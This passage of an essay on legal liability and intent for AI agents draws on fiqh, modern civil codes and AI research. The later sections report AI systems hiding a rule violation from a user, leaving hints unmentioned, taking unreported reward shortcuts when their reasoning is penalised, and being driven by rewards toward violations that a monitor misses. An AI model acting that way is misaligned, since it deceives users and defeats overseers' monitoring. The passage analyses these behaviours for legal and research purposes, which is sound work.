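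Al-Shaybani's reasoning suits the payments agent better. The firm connected the agent to the dentist's account so that it would send money, and it did. The agent may have selected the account number in a way that nobody at the firm could follow, but that is a weak reason to leave the loss with the dentist, who had no say in any of it. The Shafi'i test would be awkward to apply because an agent may act within seconds of an instruction or weeks later, and the delay has little to do with how independent it is.

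Even so, treating the firm as the direct agent is hard on it when the fault lies in the software. Article 90 determines whom the dentist can claim from, but it doesn't justify letting a developer that sold faulty software keep its profits. The firm could shift the loss to the developer by contract, if it has enough bargaining power.

### The rule in modern codes

Jordan put the older rules into its civil code of 1976. The rule on harm by people without discernment is article 256, not article 265 as Farhan cites it; *Objective Liability* and Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, both give the number as 256. Article 257 keeps the distinction between direct and indirect harm. Someone who causes harm directly must pay compensation unconditionally, while someone who causes it indirectly must pay if he transgressed, acted intentionally or did something "conducive to the harm".

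Many Jordanian scholars think the last phrase is redundant, since an act that did not lead to the harm would not be its cause. *Objective Liability* reads it as a separate ground covering harm that follows inevitably from an act, and suggests that judges could use it for AI until legislators write new rules. It would give the dentist only limited help, because misdirected payments are not an inevitable result of using a payments agent. They might be if, for example, the software could not tell apart two suppliers with the same name.

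The United Arab Emirates replaced its civil code on 1 June 2026 but kept this part of it. Articles 246 and 247 of the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025) follow the Jordanian pattern, including the disputed third ground. Article 247 also makes the direct agent responsible when a direct and an indirect agent are both involved, and makes a person who deceives another jointly liable for the resulting harm. A developer that lied about its agent's error rate might therefore have to share the loss with the firm.

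The new code is stricter about harm done through others. According to ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026), judges used to have discretion over whether a principal should pay for harm by a subordinate, but now the principal must pay if the subordinate caused the harm in the course of his duties or because of them. The code also adds a general rule on the guardian of a thing, meaning whoever actually controls it. Under article 271, a person who controls machinery, or things that need special care, must pay for any harm those things cause unless nobody could have prevented it. Courts would have to decide whether software is a thing of this kind.

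Under article 120 of Saudi Arabia's code, by contrast, a person is liable for harm that his fault causes (MISA's *Civil Transactions Law*, 2025, the investment ministry's English text). A person without discernment pays only if nobody else is liable or the person who is liable can't pay. So the country most closely associated with applying fiqh directly has moved further from article 92 than Jordan or the Emirates, at least for property. For death and injury, article 142 refers judges back to the sharia rules on compensation.

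The Saudi code also makes superiors liable for the faults of subordinates whom they supervise and direct. Lawyers' commentary on Mondaq calls this a departure from traditional Saudi law, under which the person giving orders paid compensation only if he had overcome the other's free will. The older position closely resembles article 89 of the Majalla.

An AI agent does not qualify as a subordinate under any of these codes. The Saudi and Emirati chapters on harmful acts cover acts by natural or legal persons, and a payments agent is neither. This makes it hard for a defendant to argue that the software was the direct agent, and judges are more likely to ask who used it or who had custody of it. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes custody as the most workable traditional basis for liability in Saudi law. Under article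 132, the custodian of a thing that needs special care pays for the harm it causes unless the cause was beyond his control, so the dentist would not have to prove that the firm was at fault.

But according to the same study, it is hard to say who the custodian of an autonomous system is. Both codes presume that the owner is the custodian unless custody has passed to someone else. If the bookkeeping firm rents access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, the codes would presume that the developer is the custodian, even though the firm decides which accounts the agent can use. Omoola (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, draws on an old Shafi'i rule to address a similar problem with self-driving cars. Under that rule, anyone who accompanies an animal pays for the damage it does, even if he has hired it or taken it unlawfully. The firm would therefore pay, because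 it was in charge of the agent when the money left.

The dentist's claim against the stranger does depend on what the payer knew. Both codes require a person to return money that was not due to him, unless the payer knew it was not due. When an agent makes the payment, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The agent's records may already have contained the supplier's correct account number, although nobody at the firm had looked at them. If the court treated those records as the payer's knowledge, the stranger could keep the money.

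### Risky agents and reasonable care

Secular lawyers have reached a related position without relying on the Majalla. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many laws depend on what a defendant intended. They think current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so companies could avoid liability by handing work to software. They propose holding AI agents to objective standards and making the people who design, train and use them responsible for the results.

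Judges already do this with people in two ways. They sometimes ascribe an intention, for example by treating a person who was substantially certain of a result as if he had wanted it. In other cases they compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI. Courts would presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and companies would owe reasonable care in building and using it. The presumption works much like the Hanafi treatment of the murder weapon.

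Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers a defendant's state of mind. In American free speech law, for instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. This protects some harmful speech, but a stricter rule would also deter valuable speech. Software has no liberty to protect and does not hesitate to speak for fear of a lawsuit. The argument is strong for the software itself, but liability can still deter the firm that uses it. This may be why Ayres and Balkin would often require only reasonable care rather than make companies pay for every loss.

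Suppose a language model, when asked about someone, lists crimes that person never committed. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to test it and filter its output. A user who publishes the list has a separate duty to check it first. They also divide responsibility among the company that trained the model, any company that adapted it and the one that offered it to the public, according to what each did.

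This is stricter than a rule about intent but more lenient than article 92. In the payment case, a bookkeeping firm that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe the dentist 10,000 dollars under the Majalla's rule for direct agents, but might owe nothing under a negligence rule. Ayres and Balkin narrow the gap by adding that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human worker with an AI. If the firm would have to pay for a clerk's careless transfer, it should also have to pay when software makes the same transfer.

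Legislators have begun to rule out the defence that the machine did it. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or point to someone else's fault, so they are not automatically liable. In the payment case, the firm could not leave the first row of the table simply by calling its agent independent, but the law would not require a careful firm to pay.

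The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further in one respect. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in some cases, such as when a company withholds evidence. The directive would not help the dentist, because it covers death, injury, and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss.

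In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Farhan describes, a tribunal in British Columbia dealt with such a loss. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within ninety days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

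The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and it did not need to know what the chatbot intended. This reasoning is closer to Ayres and Balkin, and to the idea of wrongful conduct in fiqh, than to the strict rule for direct agents. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how weak the airline's argument was than of what the law now requires.

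### How people judge machines

Non-lawyers also seem to care more about outcomes when a machine causes harm. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues presented roughly 6,000 Americans with more than eighty scenarios. Each participant was randomly assigned a version in which either a person or a machine performed the action, then rated qualities such as how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. The two versions were otherwise the same, so a difference in the average ratings reflects who was acting.

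In one scenario studied by Hidalgo and colleagues, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. Whoever is in charge can either save half of them for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. The attempt to save everyone fails, and many people die. Participants judged an algorithm that took this gamble more harshly than a politician, apparently because they gave the politician credit for trying. Across the scenarios, people judged humans more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes.

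These results describe how people judge, and those judgments can be wrong. Hidalgo's participants still tended to see a moderate amount of intention in machines' actions, whereas they thought that people had acted either very much on purpose or hardly at all.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 participants a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were willing to blame the system when they thought it knew about the risk. The more sophisticated it was, the more blame they shifted to it from its human user. If a jury reacted the same way, this would be a problem for the dentist, because the firm can pay and the agent can't. It is also a reason for a rule like California's, which stops a defendant from inviting that reaction.

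### Accidents and pursued harm

The main objection to judging by outcomes is that compensation does not distinguish an accident from a harm that an agent pursued. Two payments agents might each lose 10,000 dollars. One swaps two digits in an account number. The other has instructions to keep failed payments low, so when a supplier's bank keeps rejecting a transfer, the agent finds another account that will accept the money and sends it there. Their firms owe the same amount, but the agents need different repairs. A check on account numbers would probably stop the first agent from repeating its mistake, but the second might find a way round the check, because it chose the wrong account to get round a rejection.

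The difference is even clearer when no harm results. Suppose the stranger's bank notices the second transfer and blocks it. The dentist has lost no money, so nobody owes him compensation under article 92 or any of the modern codes. A firm that judged the agent only by outcomes would keep using it until the next transfer went through.

Defenders of the rule can answer that compensation has a narrower purpose. The dentist needs 10,000 dollars, and he should not have to wait for an investigation into how the agent chose an account. Jurists also separated payment from blame, since they required blood money even for a killing by mistake. And a firm that must pay for every loss has a good reason to find out why its agent keeps causing them. *Civil Liability for Damages* recommends that Saudi Arabia make insurance compulsory for risky systems, which would give insurers the same reason. It also proposes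 a fund for losses that insurance does not cover.

This is a convincing reason to pay the dentist first, but a less convincing reason never to ask about the agent's aim, because the firm has to ask about it in its own investigation. Courts may also need to ask where a law attaches heavier consequences to deliberate conduct. American copyright law, for example, allows statutory damages of up to 150,000 dollars per work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin would look at whether the people involved acted reasonably. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, without making the AI a legal person.

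Intention can matter in fiqh even in cases about money. A hunter who frightens an animal by firing his gun owes nothing for its injury unless he meant to frighten it, so a judge who knows only that the animal broke its leg can't decide the case.

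## The view that an AI agent's intention can be defined by its choices

Modern law has many rules like the one about the hunter's gun, where an act's purpose determines whether it is lawful. A trader who places an order for shares and then cancels it has usually done nothing wrong. But if the trader meant to cancel from the start and placed the order only to mislead others about demand, that is spoofing, an offence in financial law. If a program places and cancels the same orders, and programs cannot intend anything, there may have been no spoofing.

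Some computer scientists and lawyers therefore want a precise definition of functional intent, which depends only on how an agent's choices respond to results.

### Wrongs that depend on intention

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out that several wrongs in English and American law have the same structure. Deceit requires a person to know that a statement is false and to intend someone to rely on it. Suppose an invoice agent tells a supplier that its payment has gone out when it hasn't. The agent may have misread its records, or it may have wanted the supplier to stop sending reminders. If a clerk had written the message, it would be deceit only in the second case. Similarly, a person who breaks a promise has breached a contract, and may also have committed fraud if they never meant to keep it.

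An attempt may cause no harm and so leave no loss to compensate, as with the transfer that the stranger's bank blocked. Under Britain's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person commits an attempt by going beyond mere preparation with intent to commit an offence, even if the offence was impossible. Someone who tries to set off a fake bomb bought from undercover police is therefore guilty of an attempt.

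The gap also affects the people who use or own an agent. Someone who deliberately uses software to commit a crime is guilty of it, as with any other tool. But a person who merely encourages a crime is an accessory only if someone commits it, and software can't commit crimes. Ashton is most concerned with agents that learn harmful behaviour nobody asked for. A usable definition of these agents' intent would make it harder for owners to say they didn't know what their agents were trying to do.

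Courts have faced a simpler version of the problem in contract law. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused a trading program to trade at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. A contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other knows it. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. It found no knowledge of a mistake, so the exchange lost. This approach suits an AI agent less well than a price that a programmer chose months earlier, since nobody may have chosen the agent's disputed behaviour.

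### What the agent would otherwise have done

Later writers build on the definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that result. Applying this definition requires knowing which actions were open to the agent, how likely it thought their consequences were, and how much it valued each outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent these values as numbers, called utilities, and assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

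Suppose an invoice agent is deciding whether to cancel a payment to a supplier. It assigns a value of 10 to staying under the monthly spending limit, −1 to the trouble of cancelling, and −2 to the supplier running short of money. It is sure that cancelling will keep spending under the limit and leave the supplier short of money. Cancelling is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and not cancelling is worth 0, so the agent cancels.

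To find out what the agent intended by cancelling the invoice, we suppose that one of the results would have happened anyway and check whether leaving the invoice alone would then have been at least as good as cancelling it.

| What would happen anyway | Value of leaving the invoice alone | At least as good as cancelling (7)? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 0 | No |
| Spending stays under the limit | 10 | Yes |
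| The supplier runs short | −2 | No |

The agent intended to stay under the limit, because it would have had no reason to cancel if it would have stayed under anyway. It foresaw the supplier's shortage but did not intend it, because it would still have cancelled if a bigger customer's bankruptcy had been about to cause the same shortage.

The agent also intended the cancellation itself, as a means. If someone else had been about to cancel the payment, the agent could have done nothing and ended up with 10 − 2 = 8. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that mistook the invoice for a duplicate, and therefore expected no shortage, could not have intended one. Hanafi jurists reached a similar result for a hunter who mistakes a man for a deer.

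### More than one reason

The rough version fails when someone has two reasons for an act and either would have been enough. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The rough version therefore implies that he intended neither death. Al-Ghazali's man who gives money to a poor relative out of both pity and family feeling raises the same problem.

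The solution is to find the smallest set of results that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. For Louis this set contains both deaths, so he intended both. It has to be the smallest set because otherwise one could add any side effect and call that intended too.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep this solution but count a result as intended only in circumstances where the agent believed its choice would make a difference. Their example is a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If one signal fails to arrive but the submarine happens to turn towards the mines anyway, the spy wanted this result but did not intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever the spy did. Without this condition, the earlier definition could count an agent as intending a lucky result that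 it knew it could not influence, if that was the best outcome it thought possible.

### Tests on real systems

Nobody can write down a language model's utilities as they can for an imaginary invoice agent, so Ward and colleagues offer a definition of intention that relies only on behaviour. An examiner changes the situation so that a result is already guaranteed, and sees whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition gives the same answers as the one based on beliefs and values, provided that the agent would choose optimally in every changed situation and acts differently only when it gains from it.

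They apply the definition to an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept going to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not enough to explain the agent's behavior, although its developers had trained it to do that. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course to collect them.

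Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer aimed at getting help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. These demonstrations used only a few prompts, so they do not show how often the method gives a wrong answer.

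One demonstration was harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4 without the translation.

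The same could easily happen with the invoice agent. To test whether it wanted to hurt the supplier, an examiner might tell it that the supplier was about to run short of money anyway. A model trained to be considerate might then pay the invoice. The behavioural test would count this change as evidence that the agent had wanted the supplier to suffer, even though the news had made it kinder.

### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

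Criminal law often holds people responsible for results they did not aim for. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He would be just as happy if the passengers survived, so under the formal definitions he did not intend their deaths. An English court can still convict him of murder. Ashton therefore defines three kinds of intent for software, based on legal sources.

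Direct intent covers what the agent aims at. The agent must have had a choice, must have been able to observe the result, and must have foreseen that its act could cause it. The result need not be likely; otherwise an assassin could escape the charge by shooting from very far away. The agent also directly intends the necessary steps towards its aim, so the bomber directly intends the explosion.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent believes are almost certain to follow, either from the act itself or from the agent achieving its aim. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), shows why the second case matters. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they will all die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. A court can establish this without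 knowing how much the bomber valued anything. The invoice agent likewise obliquely intended the supplier's shortage, because it was sure that cancelling would cause one.

Ulterior intent is a commitment to do something later if certain circumstances arise. For example, an agent might be disposed to cancel the smallest supplier's payment whenever spending approaches the limit, even if spending has not approached it yet. Examiners may find such a commitment more easily in software than in a person, because they can create the circumstances and see what the software does. Ashton suggests that releasing an agent with a criminal commitment could already count as an attempt. This seems to stretch the 1981 Act, which requires a step beyond preparation.

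Ashton's definition of direct intent is also too broad. It lets a court infer an aim whenever the agent could have done something else that it thought less likely to cause the result. This makes sense when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. But the bomber would also directly intend the deaths, because he could have left his bomb at home, and few results would then count as only obliquely intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test separates aims from side effects more clearly, but Ashton's oblique intent is still needed to explain why a person may be held responsible for a side effect.

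### Legal duties without settling the question of minds

Legislators could give AI agents duties without first agreeing on whether the agents have minds. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should do this and require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. They think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. They use the term "legal actor" for an agent that can act in its own right and owes duties but need not have any rights.

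Infants have rights but few duties, in both fiqh and modern law. Duties without rights are much rarer, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main precedent is slavery, which they reject as a model. They base their argument instead on what agents can do. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they say, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Farhan's comparison of a robot to a knife in the killer's hand assumes a knife that can neither detect the killer's intention nor retract its blade.

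Muslim jurists, too, tied duty to understanding, but they also tied it to a relationship with God, which no legislature can create. A parliament could require an AI agent to obey tax law without making it a *mukallaf*, someone accountable to God for their duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that software can have some of the mental states that laws mention. They describe an intention as, at least largely, a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. A court could infer an agent's intention from its instructions, the information it had, its written reasoning and, as the science improves, its internal workings. They argue that if an agent keeps pressing a vulnerable person to send money, hardly anyone would deny that it intended, in some relevant sense, to get the money.

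Their proposal doesn't depend on winning that argument, because legislators could write offences for AI agents that leave out the mental element. An agent might break a rule against deceptive selling if it made a false statement and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. It works for deceptive selling because false statements are undesirable whatever their purpose, but it would work badly for spoofing, which only its purpose distinguishes from cancelling an order.

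Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality, but doubts that agents would keep complying. More than forty scholars met to discuss law-following AI in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

Other work looks for ways to fit AI agents into existing criminal and civil law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds a clear responsibility gap in the cases it examines, and considers widening the definition of intent, making agents legal persons, or treating them as equivalent to human actors. It also notes that punishment is difficult because a penalty imposed on a whole model would fall on every running copy, including those that had done nothing wrong.

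*Operational Agency* (2026) uses an agent's goal-directedness as a stand-in for a guilty mind, much as courts infer a company's intent from its policies. If developers rewarded a model for bypassing copyright protections, for example, the reward would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. But the reward is better evidence of the developers' intent than of the model's, because a model can learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The first CoinRun agent's developers rewarded it for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

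### The counterfactual test and the murder weapon

A Hanafi judge who infers intent from the use of a blade and an examiner who reruns an AI agent both assess intention without observing it directly. The judge relies on what people usually intend when they strike with a blade and need not know much about the particular killer, whereas the examiner tries to find out what the particular agent would have done if a given result had already been secured. This comparison is only an analogy and has no juristic authority.

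The counterfactual test could in principle correct some of the weapon test's errors. A judge would ask whether the man with the boulder, whom Abu Hanifa's rule spared from execution, would still have dropped it if the sleeper had been about to die anyway. But a medieval court could not have used this test, because it had no way to recreate the situation with that change and see what the man did.

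With AI agents the difficulty is often the reverse, because an examiner may be able to run the agent again but has little experience of what its acts usually mean. Nobody knows why payment agents cancel invoices as well as people know what swords are for, and what people learn about one model may not hold for the next. Ashton similarly argues that common sense helps jurors judge other people but may mislead them about software.

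Oblique intent is closer to the test that Abu Hanifa's pupils preferred, which was whether the means usually kills. Both depend on how likely the death was, and neither requires a court to know what the killer wanted. However, the pupils relied on how often the means kills, whereas Ashton relies on the agent's own estimate of the danger. An agent that badly underestimated the danger, or made no prediction at all, would therefore lack oblique intent under Ashton's definition, even if it used a means that would meet the pupils' test.

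### Thermostats, changing preferences and past acts

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but leaves it off if sunshine is going to warm the room anyway. So under the behavioural test, the thermostat seems to intend to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that it becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent. Ashton requires more, including a model of how the agent's own actions cause results, which an ordinary thermostat lacks.

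One could also reply that a thermostat does have an aim in this thin sense, but that little follows from it. Fiqh already separates having an aim from deserving blame in the case of the child with the knife. On this view, functional intent can help a court tell spoofing from an ordinary cancelled order, but it can't establish that the software deserves blame. This seems the better reply, although it means functional intent can't be used by itself to grade guilt.

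A more serious objection is that the definitions assume fairly stable preferences. A language model may choose differently when the same request is worded slightly differently, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far such models fit their assumptions. Defenders can point out that people are inconsistent too, and courts still attribute intentions to them. An examiner can also try many wordings and look for a pattern. If the invoice agent stops cancelling whenever the limit is safe, whatever the wording, its aim is stable enough for most purposes. If its choice changes with the wording, the examiner should conclude that the test has failed to find an aim.

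Whether an agent counts as intending a result can also depend on how the examiner describes the case. In the worked example, the cancellation and the supplier's shortage were separate results, and the agent intended only the cancellation. Suppose the examiner treats them as a single result, "the supplier goes without its money". If that were going to happen anyway, and spending stayed under the limit as a consequence, the agent could do nothing and end up with 8, so it now counts as intending the shortage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the model used, and suggest that merging two results makes sense when the agent cannot imagine one without the other. This helps, but the examiner then has to know something about how the agent sees the situation before starting the test.

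Finally, a court usually has to judge one act that has already happened. An examiner may be able to restore the agent's instructions and records and rerun the case, unless the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. But the same model can act differently each time. Suppose the agent cancels the invoice in 90 out of 100 reruns with the limit in force, and in 4 out of 100 when the limit is safe. The limit clearly affects the agent's behavior, but the agent sometimes cancels without that reason, and an examiner can't tell from the reruns whether the original cancellation was one of those times.

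## What stated reasons and model internals reveal about an agent's aims

Rerunning an agent can show what usually makes it cancel invoices. For the original cancellation, an examiner can also read the notes the agent wrote at the time and, if the developer has kept the model, study the activity inside it. The notes are somewhat like a confession, and jurists had strict rules about when a court could accept one.

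### Confession in fiqh

A confession (*iqrar*) is a person's statement that he committed an offence or owes something to someone else. Zakariyah ranks it as the strongest proof of guilt, since people seldom admit to things that will harm them. A court accepts it only from a sane adult who speaks freely, in explicit words and without a suspicious motive. Saying "I took it" rather than "I stole his property," for example, is not a confession of theft. In the Majalla's example of a suspicious motive, a dying man says he owes money to one of his heirs. The court accepts this only if the other heirs confirm it, because he may be trying to cheat them of their shares.

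A confession binds only the person who makes it. If one of several murder suspects confesses and implicates the others, the court needs separate evidence to convict the others. In 2001 a sharia court in the Nigerian state of Sokoto convicted Safiyyatu Husseini of adultery, partly on her own confession. She had named Yakubu Abubakar as the father of her child, but he denied it and the court acquitted him. An appeal court overturned her conviction the following year. Zakariyah argues that the authorities should have investigated Abubakar more thoroughly, and questions whether anyone should have interrogated Husseini at all.

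Most jurists reject coerced confessions. A few accept them, citing the case of a woman whom Muhammad's Companions forced to hand over a letter she was secretly carrying to his enemies in Mecca. Zakariyah replies that Muhammad already knew about the letter through revelation. The letter was also proof in itself, so nobody had to rely on the woman's word.

Whether a person can withdraw a confession depends on whose right the offence violated. Adultery and drinking violate only God's right, and most jurists let people withdraw a confession to either. When a man named Ma'iz confessed to adultery, Muhammad suggested that he had only kissed the woman. Ma'iz later ran from his stoning and was caught and killed, and Muhammad asked why the people had not let him go. Jurists who don't allow withdrawal answer that Muhammad would have made someone pay blood money for Ma'iz if running away had cancelled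 the confession, and he never did.

Nobody can withdraw a confession to a killing, because the victim's family would lose its right. Theft involves both kinds of right. A thief who takes back his confession escapes the fixed punishment, since doubt is enough to prevent it, but the confession still obliges him to return the goods or pay for them.

### Whether an agent can confess

Under the majority view of legal capacity, nothing an AI agent writes is a confession, so the jurists' conditions for confessions apply to it only by analogy. An agent can easily meet the condition that a confession be explicit. The rule that a confession binds only the confessor also carries over easily. If the invoice agent writes that the company wanted it to cut costs no matter what, the supplier still needs the company's actual instructions to prove that the company wanted this.

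The harder condition is the absence of a suspicious motive. Much of what an agent writes about its reasons is favourable to it, and fiqh treats a statement in one's own favour differently from a confession. A person who denies a claim normally has to swear an oath, which is a serious matter for someone who fears God but has no effect on software. So an agent's note that it thought the invoice was a duplicate should carry less weight than a note that it wanted to save money.

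But even an admission is weaker evidence from an agent than from a person. People's confessions are credible because they expose the speaker to penalties, such as fines, that an agent doesn't face. Language models also tend to agree with whoever is questioning them. If the supplier's lawyer asks the agent whether it cancelled the payment to stay under the limit, it may apologise and say yes, whether or not it did. It may also have no memory of the act apart from the log, in which case its explanation is closer to someone else's interpretation of the log than to a recollection.

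Notes that an agent writes before it acts avoid the problem of leading questions. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. Nobody had tried to trick it. In its notes, Gemini 3 recognised that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned in the notes about hiding it. This is much better evidence than a later apology, because the notes came first and contradicted what the agent told the user. It is a single case, though, and even incriminating notes can be incomplete.

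### Hints that models used and did not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) directly tests whether notes are faithful. Researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Another supplied an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so faithful notes would have mentioned it.

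Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint was about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Notes that left out the hint were longer on average than notes that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They sometimes wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

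The models tested were from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that something had no influence on an agent just because the agent's notes don't mention it.

It is also a case in which a model can rather easily be unfaithful, since copying an answer takes no reasoning. Later in 2025, METR ran similar tests with clues that were harder to use. When a model could not use the clue without reasoning in writing, that reasoning nearly always appeared in its notes. Notes should therefore be better evidence of an elaborate plan than of a simple preference. If the invoice agent had spread its payments over three months to hide the overspending, it would probably have needed to work this out in its notes. Noticing that the limit was close and cancelling one invoice takes little reasoning, so the agent could have done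 it without writing anything down.

### When training penalises the notes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, as o3 did when METR asked it for faster code. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

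By the end of the run, terms connected with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's notes, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of actual shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

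In a comparable run where the notes were no longer visible to the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but it supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

The jurists rejected forced confessions because a person under threat may admit to something he didn't do. Here the pressure had the opposite effect, and the model stopped admitting what it had done. In both cases the statement is weaker evidence because someone punished, or threatened to punish, one of the possible answers. To rely on the invoice agent's notes, an examiner would need to know whether its developer had ever penalised such notes, and the company using the agent may be unable to find out.

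Some models are also good at controlling what they write in their notes when told to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that rewards can distort an agent's reasoning even when nobody scores that reasoning. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for keeping spending under the limit. If it obeys a rule against cancelling approved invoices, it succeeds half the time, for an expected 5 points. If it breaks the rule, it always succeeds, but a monitor catches it one time in five and takes away 20 points, for an expected 10 − 4 = 6. Training on these rewards favours breaking the rule. It can also favour any reasoning that leads the agent to break it, such as a note concluding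 that the rule was never meant for small suppliers.

A note like that might be faithful, because the agent would not have cancelled the invoice without it. It would still be a poor guide to the agent's aim, since the reasoning survived training because of the outcome it led to. The man in al-Ghazali's example who armed a highway robber out of generosity may also have believed his own explanation. Baum's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how common such reasoning is.

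### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and transforms these lists, layer by layer, to predict what comes next. Researchers look for patterns in the numbers that correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a spending limit. One method is to compare the numbers when the model processes text about the idea with those when it processes other text. Researchers can then check whether the pattern is present at a given moment, or remove or replace it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

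Reading a model's internals without altering them can mislead, because an idea may be present without affecting what the agent does. The invoice agent might clearly represent the supplier's shortage of money but cancel the payment for some other reason. Altering that representation and seeing whether the agent still cancels is a better test of whether it mattered.

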